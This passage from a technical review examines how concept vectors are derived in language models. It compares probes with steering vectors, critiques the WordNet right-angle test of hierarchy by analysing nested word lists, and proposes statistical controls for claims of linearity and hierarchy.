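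Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using true and false answers and positive and negative reviews. They took the hidden state at the final token of each text, about 44% of the way through the model, and computed a family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)^(−1) Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two groups' means and Σ is the covariance within the groups. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for the covariance, as a good probe does. A very large λ gives the plain difference of means. They measured how well each direction detected the concept and how strongly it steered the output. They kept the comparison fair by fixing how much each intervention changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

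In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was closer to the covariance-corrected end than the best steering vector was. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe steered the model only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means did. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths, the best probe and the best steering vector were separated in the same way in 59 of 60 cases.

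Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe steered sentiment about as well as the difference of means, and that directions between the two did 27–56% better. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that classifier weights produced more joyful film reviews than the difference of means did. However, when Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the same kind of text they used for steering, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, so a mismatch between texts may explain much of it.

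They also used a linear map to move vectors from one model to another, and found that probes and steering vectors each transferred well only under their own transformation rule. The distinction Yao and colleagues draw therefore matters in practice.

Steering can also fail when the direction has little connection to the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how easily a linear readout through the unembedding matrix could recover each of 24 concepts. The rank correlation between this measure and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Where a non-linear probe found the concept but the linear readout didn't, adding the difference of means failed to steer the model. A failure to steer is therefore evidence against one direction at one layer, and the model may still represent the concept in another form.

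### Two recent studies of concept geometry

Few studies check whether their conclusions hold when the method of deriving vectors changes. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, did so for one step of the method. They derived vectors for 360 words from four prompts, such as "Tell me about [word]", by averaging over all the tokens of each prompt and then over the prompts. They also built 32 axes, such as soft–hard, each by averaging the differences within ten pairs of antonyms. The vectors came from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B and from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B.

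The words' positions along the axes correlated with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Pairs of axes with a high cosine also tended to correspond to scales that were linked in people's ratings. Kozlowski and Boutyline report consistent results when they used the activation at the prompt's final token instead of the mean, and similar performance across the four prompts, but they give no figures for either comparison. This stability makes sense because all the words appear in the same prompts. Whatever a prompt contributes equally to every word adds the same constant to their positions, which doesn't change the correlation.

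They then added each axis to the hidden states at the target word. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for instance, should also make the model more likely to call it soft. The size of these side effects followed the cosines between the axes. This is evidence that raw cosines at that layer are meaningful, because they predict behaviour. Testing whether whitened cosines predict it better would help in choosing between the two coordinate systems.

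*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* averages the vectors of a word's own tokens and tests no other method. It compares the vectors of about 1,000 words in a neutral template with their vectors in five other templates, such as one about typical situations. The first principal component of these shifts accounts for only 7–15% of their variance, and the paper concludes that no single direction captures how context moves concepts.

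But the paper's other figures show that a typical shift lies only about 38° to 50° from the average shift, whereas random directions would be about 90° away. Computing a covariance subtracts the mean, which removes any shift common to all the words before the principal components are calculated. The words seem to move in a largely shared direction, with substantial differences between them. The shared part may simply come from the change of template. The evidence for variation between words is stronger, because the pattern of shifts in one model predicted the shifts of held-out words in other models better than shuffled or random versions did. It is unknown whether last-token vectors would show the same pattern.

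### Controls for a linearity claim

**Held-out words.** With thousands of dimensions, almost any division of a short word list looks linear. If we label half of 100 random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions "mammal" and compute the difference of means, the "mammals" will project to about +0.1 on this direction and the rest to about −0.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.016. The two groups separate perfectly even though the labels are arbitrary. New random vectors would project to around zero whatever their label, so only words not used to compute the vector can provide evidence of linearity. As with category members, all forms of a word belong on the same side of the split.

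Rerunning the analysis with shuffled labels shows what score it would give if the labels were unrelated to the vectors. Each rerun should repeat every choice the researcher made by looking at scores, such as the layer or the lens. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Matching countries with the wrong capitals doesn't change the mean difference across word pairs, because it is always the mean of the capitals minus the mean of the countries. A real control for that vector has to swap the two words in a random half of the pairs. Mismatched pairs can still help show what the direction represents. If "Athens" minus "China" lines up with the direction as well as "Athens" minus "Greece" does, the direction represents the contrast between cities and countries rather than the relation between a country and its capital.

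If a linear probe performs better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, this shows that the vectors contain information about the concept, but not that a linear description is the best one. Lee and colleagues note that such tests can reject a particular kind of randomness without establishing the hypothesis. Comparing the linear probe with a small non-linear one on the same held-out words tests linearity more directly.

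A prefix or suffix often adds a token, so the differences in a list of word pairs may all share a component that reflects only the extra token. Translations can have the same problem, because tokenizers built mainly from English text tend to split non-English words into more pieces. Researchers should repeat the test on pairs whose two words have the same number of tokens. If too few pairs remain, running the test on random strings with the original token counts can show how much of the shared direction comes from length alone.

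A second recipe for the concept vector should be likely to fail in a different way from the first. Shared endings can distort last-token vectors and shared beginnings can distort mean-pooled ones, so a result that appears with both methods is unlikely to come from either kind of overlap. Comparing the conclusions is better than comparing the vectors, since two recipes can place the same pattern in different directions. If the vector is meant for steering, the second recipe should include the plain difference of means, even if another direction detects the concept better. Two recipes applied to the same prompts will share any bias in those prompts, so the second test should use new prompts.

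## How the choice changes tests of hierarchy

A model could have one direction for "animal" and another for "mammal" without representing mammals as a kind of animal, so a test of hierarchy needs a prediction about how the two vectors are related. The best-known prediction is a specific angle, which Park and colleagues found across hundreds of WordNet categories. But lists of unrelated words can produce the same angle if one list contains the other, so the result depends on how the researcher samples the words for each vector.

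### The predicted right angle

Let ℓ(animal) and ℓ(mammal) be the category vectors that Park and colleagues compute from whitened unembedding rows. They predict that the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's:

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

Making the output more animal-like shouldn't change the odds of a mammal relative to other animals. If it did, the "animal" vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

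The proof starts from their definition of a category vector. Every member's row has a dot product of ‖ℓ‖² with the vector, and every other row has a dot product of zero. The difference ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) therefore has the following dot products:

- with the row of any mammal, ‖ℓ(mammal)‖² − ‖ℓ(animal)‖²
- with the row of any other animal, −‖ℓ(animal)‖²
- with any other row, 0

Adding this difference to the final hidden state favours mammals over other animals and affects all the words within each group equally, so it is the steering vector for the contrast between mammals and other animals. That contrast exists only within the category of animals, so adding ℓ(animal) must leave it unchanged. In whitened coordinates, the vector that steers a concept also measures it, so the dot product of ℓ(animal) and the difference must be zero.

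The child's vector is the parent's vector plus a perpendicular part, so the parent, the child and their difference form a right triangle. If ℓ(animal) has length 3 and the difference has length 4, ℓ(mammal) has length 5. If ℓ(bird) is also ℓ(animal) plus a perpendicular part of length 4, and that part is perpendicular to the one for "mammal", the cosine between ℓ(mammal) and ℓ(bird) is 9/25 = 0.36 because both contain ℓ(animal).

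Unlike the cosine between two categories, this relation shows which one is broader. Swapping the roles gives ℓ(mammal) · (ℓ(animal) − ℓ(mammal)) = 9 − 25 = −16, a cosine of −0.8.

The relation also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If a researcher scales both vectors to length 1, the cosine being tested becomes −√((1 − c)/2), where c is the cosine between parent and child. In the example, c is 0.6 and the result is −0.45. The result can be zero only if the two vectors are identical. This test is therefore unsuitable for classifier weights, whose length has no meaning, and for the unit-length membership vectors of Sakata and colleagues.

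### The WordNet results

Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference for the WordNet synsets that passed their filter. WordNet isn't a perfect tree, so they merged any parent that had only one child with that child, and chose one parent for any synset that had several. In Gemma-2B, the cosines were close to zero, as predicted, and the findings for Llama-3-8B were largely the same.

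They also tested whether the vectors could control the model's output. They scaled the difference between the vectors for two parent categories to length 1, added it to the final hidden state, and measured the change in log-odds between pairs of words. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over all the pairs.

| Vector added | Change between the parents' words | Pair of child categories | Change between the children's words |
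|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory, because the vector strongly raises the odds of animals over plants but doesn't raise the odds of reptiles over mammals. But the standard deviation is 1.22, so the odds between a particular reptile and a particular mammal still typically change by a factor of about three.

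The small averages in the last column are also weaker evidence than they seem. Whitening gives the rows a variance of 1 in every direction, so adding any vector of length 1 changes the log-odds between two randomly chosen tokens by 0 ± 1.41. The result for mammals and reptiles is close to that. The large changes in the second column come partly from the method, because Park and colleagues tested the vectors on the words they had used to estimate them. Repeating the experiment with shuffled rows would show how much of the table depends on meaning.

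### Emotions and nonsense categories

Golechha and colleagues ran the same analysis on a set of emotions, such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories of around a hundred random words each. Both sets produced plots like those for animals, with right angles where the theory predicts them for a real hierarchy. The researchers concluded that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

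They attribute this to the number of dimensions, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. This argument applies to only some of the predictions. Park and colleagues prove four relations, and the last column of the table shows the cosine expected if all the category vectors were perpendicular and equal in length.

| Vector | Predicted to be perpendicular to | Cosine for unrelated vectors |
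|---|---|---|
| ℓ(animal) | ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) | −0.71 |
| ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) | ℓ(dog) − ℓ(mammal) | −0.50 |
| ℓ(animal) | ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal) | 0 |
| ℓ(animal) − ℓ(plant) | ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal) | 0 |

In a space this large, the predictions about the difference between two siblings, such as "bird" and "mammal", hold for almost any vectors, but the predictions about the difference between a child and its parent do not. If the parent's vector is unrelated to the child's, subtracting it from the child's leaves a result that points partly away from the parent's, so the cosine between the two is negative. A cosine near zero requires the child's vector to contain the parent's, and the number of dimensions doesn't explain why the nonsense categories would meet that requirement.

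The critics also objected that joy and sadness are opposites, so their vectors should point in opposite directions rather than be perpendicular. This is less convincing because, in this framework, ℓ(sadness) separates sad words from all other words, and most of those, such as "chair", aren't joyful. Joy and sadness are siblings under "emotion", so their vectors should have a positive cosine, as those for "mammal" and "bird" do. The direction from sadness to joy is given by the difference between their vectors.

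Their point about simplices is stronger. Park and colleagues predict that the vectors of sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, so nonsense categories also pass this test. The plots do show the members' rows gathering near the corners, but those same words again determined where the corners are.

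### How nested lists produce the angle

The nonsense categories can pass because every word in a child's list is also in the parent's list. To see why this matters, suppose that all the words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, so that no two words are related. The parent vector p is the mean of 100 words, and the child vector c is the mean of 20 of them. Each of the 20 words contributes 1/100 × 1/20 to the dot product of the two means:

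p · c = 20 × (1/100) × (1/20) = 1/100

The squared length of p is also 1/100, so p · (c − p) is exactly zero. Member averaging has therefore made unrelated words look perfectly hierarchical. The same calculation gives zero for all four relations in the table above.

The result changes if the parent's sample leaves out some of the child's words. Let f be the share of the child's sample that is also in the parent's sample, n the number of words in the parent's sample and m the number in the child's. Then

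cos(p, c − p) = −(1 − f) / √(1 + n/m − 2f)

With n = 100 and m = 20, the cosine is 0 if all the child's words are in the parent's sample, −0.14 if 70% are, and −0.41 if none are. A researcher who uses the full lists will therefore find a right angle whether or not the words have anything in common.

This argument works only if the word vectors are averaged. Suppose the parent has four words and the child has two of them. If the researcher adds the vectors instead, p · c is 2 and the squared length of p is 4, so p · (c − p) is −2. With means, both values are 1/4, so p and c − p are orthogonal. Adding instead of averaging changes only the lengths of p and c, which is another example of how much the test depends on length.

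Real words are related, but nested lists still constrain the result. If the child categories divide up all of the parent's words, the parent mean is the average of the child means, weighted by size. The values of p · (c − p), weighted the same way, must then average to zero whatever the vectors are, so one child can have a positive value only if another has a negative one. With such lists, the test can therefore show that some children's words are more typical of the parent than others, but not that the model represents the hierarchy.

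Park and colleagues use the discriminant estimator rather than a plain mean, so these calculations apply only approximately to their vectors. But when they shuffled the rows among the words and kept the lists the same, the right angles remained. They attribute this to set inclusion, meaning that one list contains the other.

### The reply and its limits

After the criticism, Park and colleagues added several controls. In the first, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category. They found cosines far from zero and concluded that the right angles aren't a byproduct of high-dimensional space. This conclusion is correct, but the calculation for unrelated vectors already gives a cosine of −0.71 without any data. A random parent usually shares neither meaning nor words with the child, so this control can't be used to determine whether shared meaning or shared words produce the right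 angle.

Park and colleagues' second control addresses set inclusion. They drew 70% of the words for each synset independently, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosines stayed close to zero with the real rows but not with shuffled rows, for which they mention a value of −0.2. The formula above gives −0.2 at 70% overlap if the parent has about 2.6 times as many words as the child, so the shuffled result is roughly what we would expect from unrelated words.

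The difference between real and shuffled rows is good evidence that the right angles don't come from the lists alone. To see what else could explain the difference, suppose each parent has five child categories, with a cosine of 0.3 between two words from the same child and 0.1 between two words from different children. The parent's sample contains 20 words from each child, and the child's sample contains 20 words. The last column replaces the child's sample with 20 words chosen evenly from all five children.

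| Share of the child's sample also in the parent's | Unrelated words | Real child category | Arbitrary selection of the parent's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.14 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 0% | −0.41 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

Real categories differ from unrelated words by 0.13 at 70% overlap and by 0.37 with no overlap, so separate samples would make the test much more sensitive. But even then it barely distinguishes a real child category from an arbitrary selection of the parent's words. A right angle in separate samples shows that the parent's members have something in common, but it is weak evidence that "mammal" is a category of its own within "animal".

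One can test the child category by projecting new words onto the child-minus-parent difference. In the same example, a mammal in neither sample has a dot product of 0.16 with this difference, and any other animal has −0.04. If the "child" is an arbitrary selection of animals, both values are zero.

Different forms of a word could also explain part of the gap between real and shuffled rows. If a noun has four forms in the lists, the chance that at least one is in the parent's 70% sample is over 99%, and leaving out "dogs" changes little if "dog" is still there. Suppose the forms of a noun have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and different nouns are unrelated. With four forms per noun, 25 nouns in the parent and five in the child, the expected cosine at 70% is about −0.06 instead of −0.14. Shuffling removes the similarity between forms, so comparing real rows with shuffled ones exaggerates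 how much of the right angle comes from categories.

The best evidence for hierarchy in these experiments is the similarity between sibling categories. In the unshuffled rows, the cosines between category vectors follow distances in WordNet, so siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" are similar. After shuffling, parents and children remain similar because they share words, but siblings become nearly perpendicular. Siblings mostly have separate word lists, so set inclusion can't produce their similarity. The similarity between siblings shows that related categories have related words, which is a weaker claim than the theorem about right angles.

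### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Even if the pattern reflects the words' meanings, the model may not have a special mechanism for representing hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. They measure the association between words i and j as

M = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

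Here P(i, j) is the probability that the two words appear close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities. M is zero if the words appear together no more often than by chance, and it can't exceed 2. In English Wikipedia, the average M falls roughly exponentially as the distance between two words in WordNet grows. For example, "tree" and "plant" appear together more often than "tree" and "organism".

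Word2vec learns its vectors from co-occurrence, and earlier work showed that one can approximate them using the main eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector is a pattern of positive and negative values across the words, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the association the pattern accounts for. For example, suppose that for the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", M is 1 for a word with itself, 0.3 between the two plants and between the two animals, and 0.1 between a plant and an animal.

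| Pattern (flower, tree, bird, fish) | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, +, + | Nothing | 1.5 |
| +, +, −, − | Plants from animals | 1.1 |
| +, −, 0, 0 | Flower from tree | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, +, − | Bird from fish | 0.7 |

In this example, the broad division accounts for more of the association than the narrow ones whenever words in the same branch are more strongly associated than words in different branches. Nava and Wyart prove a general version for binary trees in which association depends only on distance and falls as distance grows. In these trees, the main patterns separate the large branches before the small ones.

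Their main test represents each node by the vector of its own word instead of averaging its members' vectors, so a parent and child have no word list to share. They sampled up to 5,000 WordNet trees of 15 nodes for each root and compared the main eigenvectors predicted by the theory with those of the actual vectors. Both the co-occurrence vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding rows matched the predictions much better than versions with shuffled words. They report similar conclusions for Gemma with and without whitening, so whitening probably does not create the pattern.

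As with other row-based methods, the words had to be single tokens. Nava and Wyart also removed words without a clear main sense, which left 11,735 synset-word pairs.

They then repeated the right-angle test with the 70% samples, on both Gemma's rows and artificial vectors built from the fitted curve. The artificial vectors contain only WordNet distances and the rate at which association falls with distance. In both cases, the child-minus-parent differences were nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, while randomly chosen parents gave values well away from zero. The angle in the artificial vectors wasn't exactly 90°, even without noise.

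This part of the evidence has the same weakness as the original test. Two independent 70% samples still share many words, and using a random parent removes both the shared words and the shared meaning. This baseline therefore rules out only that any two categories would give a right angle. It doesn't show how much of the result comes from the exponential curve and how much from the overlap. Running the test on the artificial vectors with samples that share no words, and again after shuffling the words, would distinguish the two effects.

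The eigenvector test is stronger evidence that co-occurrence is enough to produce hierarchical geometry. We would learn nothing about the model from the right angles if they came only from nested lists. If co-occurrence explains them, they are a real property of the model's vectors, but they don't show that training arranged the vectors this way so that the model could change one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart accept that the arrangement may be useful to the model but argue that usefulness isn't its cause. Steering experiments are needed to test whether the model relies on the arrangement.

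### Categories as sets of attributes

Unlike the methods above, which define a category by its words, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines it by its attributes. A bird has feathers, lays eggs and can usually fly, and an eagle has these attributes plus others, such as hunting. One concept falls under another if it has all of the other's attributes, so testing whether an eagle is a kind of bird means comparing their lists of attributes.

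Xiong derives the vectors in several steps:

1. For each name of a concept, average the last hidden states over all the tokens.
2. Average the results over the synonyms in the synset. For one breed of dog, these include "German shepherd", "German police dog" and "alsatian".
3. Have GPT-4o list attributes for each domain and mark which concepts have them.
4. For each attribute, compute a direction (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) from the means and covariances of the concepts with and without it.
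5. Describe each concept by its projections onto all the attribute directions, and scale this profile to length 1.

The score for "A is a kind of B" is a weighted average over the attributes. The logistic function σ maps each of A's projections to a number between 0 and 1, and attributes on which B has a higher projection get more weight. Suppose "bird" projects equally onto "flies" and "has feathers" but has zero projection on "hunts", while "eagle" projects equally onto all three. After scaling, the correct statement, "an eagle is a kind of bird", scores only slightly higher (0.64) than "a bird is a kind of eagle" (0.61).

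Xiong compared the scores with WordNet in five domains. The table gives F1, which combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations found. The first number in each cell is for the baseline, averages without the covariance correction, and the second is for the directions in step 4. Random baselines scored between 33 and 51.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
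|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 66.7, 77.1 | 63.4, 75.1 | 64.9, 72.1 |
| Plants | 63.8, 70.4 | 60.9, 71.4 | 60.5, 57.1 |
| Food | 55.7, 75.4 | 50.6, 75.6 | 54.8, 62.0 |
| Events | 59.1, 68.3 | 55.6, 65.6 | 55.0, 61.8 |
| Cognition | 56.8, 69.6 | 53.4, 66.4 | 52.6, 61.1 |

The corrected directions do better in 14 of the 15 cases, all except plants in Mistral. The largest gap is for food in Gemma. A researcher who tried only averages might conclude that Gemma hardly represents which foods are kinds of other foods, but the corrected directions recover many of these relations from the same hidden states.

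These results support the view that hidden states contain information about hierarchy, but they don't establish that the model stores concepts as a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a closest common superconcept and subconcept. Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds produce a lattice, but the proof holds for any table of objects and attributes, including one made from random directions. The F1 scores are the main evidence on whether the lattice matches real categories, which the proof can't settle.

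Some of the examples suggest the match is loose. The closest common superconcepts of "dog" and "wolf" include "animal" and "canine", as they should. But the top common subconcepts of "horse" and "zebra" are "horse", "pony" and "stallion", even though nothing is both a horse and a zebra. These concepts seem to resemble both animals rather than fall under both.

Two further checks would make the F1 scores easier to interpret. WordNet names often contain the parent's name, as in "German shepherd dog", and averaging over tokens makes such names similar to "dog" because of the shared word. The scores should therefore also be computed for pairs with no words in common. GPT-4o's table of attributes may also predict many of the relations by itself, which could be tested by computing the scores directly from the table, without any hidden states.

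### What each recipe can show

Studies of hierarchy make several different claims, and a recipe that works for one of them may not work for another.

| Recipe | Claim about hierarchy it can test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The label's own unembedding row | Words in the same branch are closer than words in different branches | The label may differ from the category, and it must be a single token |
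| Member mean or discriminant estimator | The child's vector contains the parent's | The two samples share words |
| Classifier weights or unit-length membership vectors | Members match the right parent, and siblings resemble each other | The vectors have no meaningful length, so the right angle can't be tested |
| Attribute profile | One concept falls under another | The result depends on the list of attributes and on shared tokens |

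A failed right-angle test with unit-length vectors therefore doesn't contradict a successful one with the discriminant estimator. A high cosine between "dog" and "animal" doesn't show that the model represents dogs as a kind of animal, because "dog" and "leash" might also have a high cosine.

Member averaging can extend the right-angle test to multi-token words by using last-token vectors instead of unembedding rows. The hidden states' common component then becomes a serious problem, because it can push the cosine toward zero even for unrelated words. In the earlier example with unrelated words and no overlap between the samples, adding the same vector of length 1 to every word, at right angles to all of them, raises the cosine from −0.41 to −0.04. The parent's vector then consists almost entirely of the common component, which cancels in the child-minus-parent difference. Subtracting the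 average vector of a wide range of words before the test should remove most of this effect.

### Controls for a hierarchy claim

The controls below rule out different explanations, so a study needs more than one of them.

| Control | What the researcher changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random parent | Replaces the parent with an unrelated category | Any two categories would give the result, for example because of a common component |
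| Shuffled words | Gives each word another word's vector but keeps the lists | The structure of the lists produces the result |
| Separate samples | Uses no word for both parent and child | Shared words produce the result |
| Arbitrary child | Replaces the child with a mixed selection of the parent's words | Any part of the parent would give the result |
| Untrained weights | Runs the same analysis on a model with random weights | The tokenizer and architecture produce the result |

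To keep the samples separate, the researcher can divide the parent's words into two halves once, then compute the parent's vector from one half and the children's vectors from the other. All forms of a noun should go into the same half. Each half should also contain a similar mix of the child categories, or the parent's vector may represent some children better than others. Splitting the words leaves fewer for each vector, so narrow categories may become too small to test.

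The untrained model is most useful for hidden states. Its unembedding rows are random, so with nested lists they should reproduce the right angles calculated for unrelated words. But its hidden states still depend on which tokens a name contains, so "polar bear" and "brown bear" may be similar even before training. A study of animal names should therefore report how much training increases that similarity.
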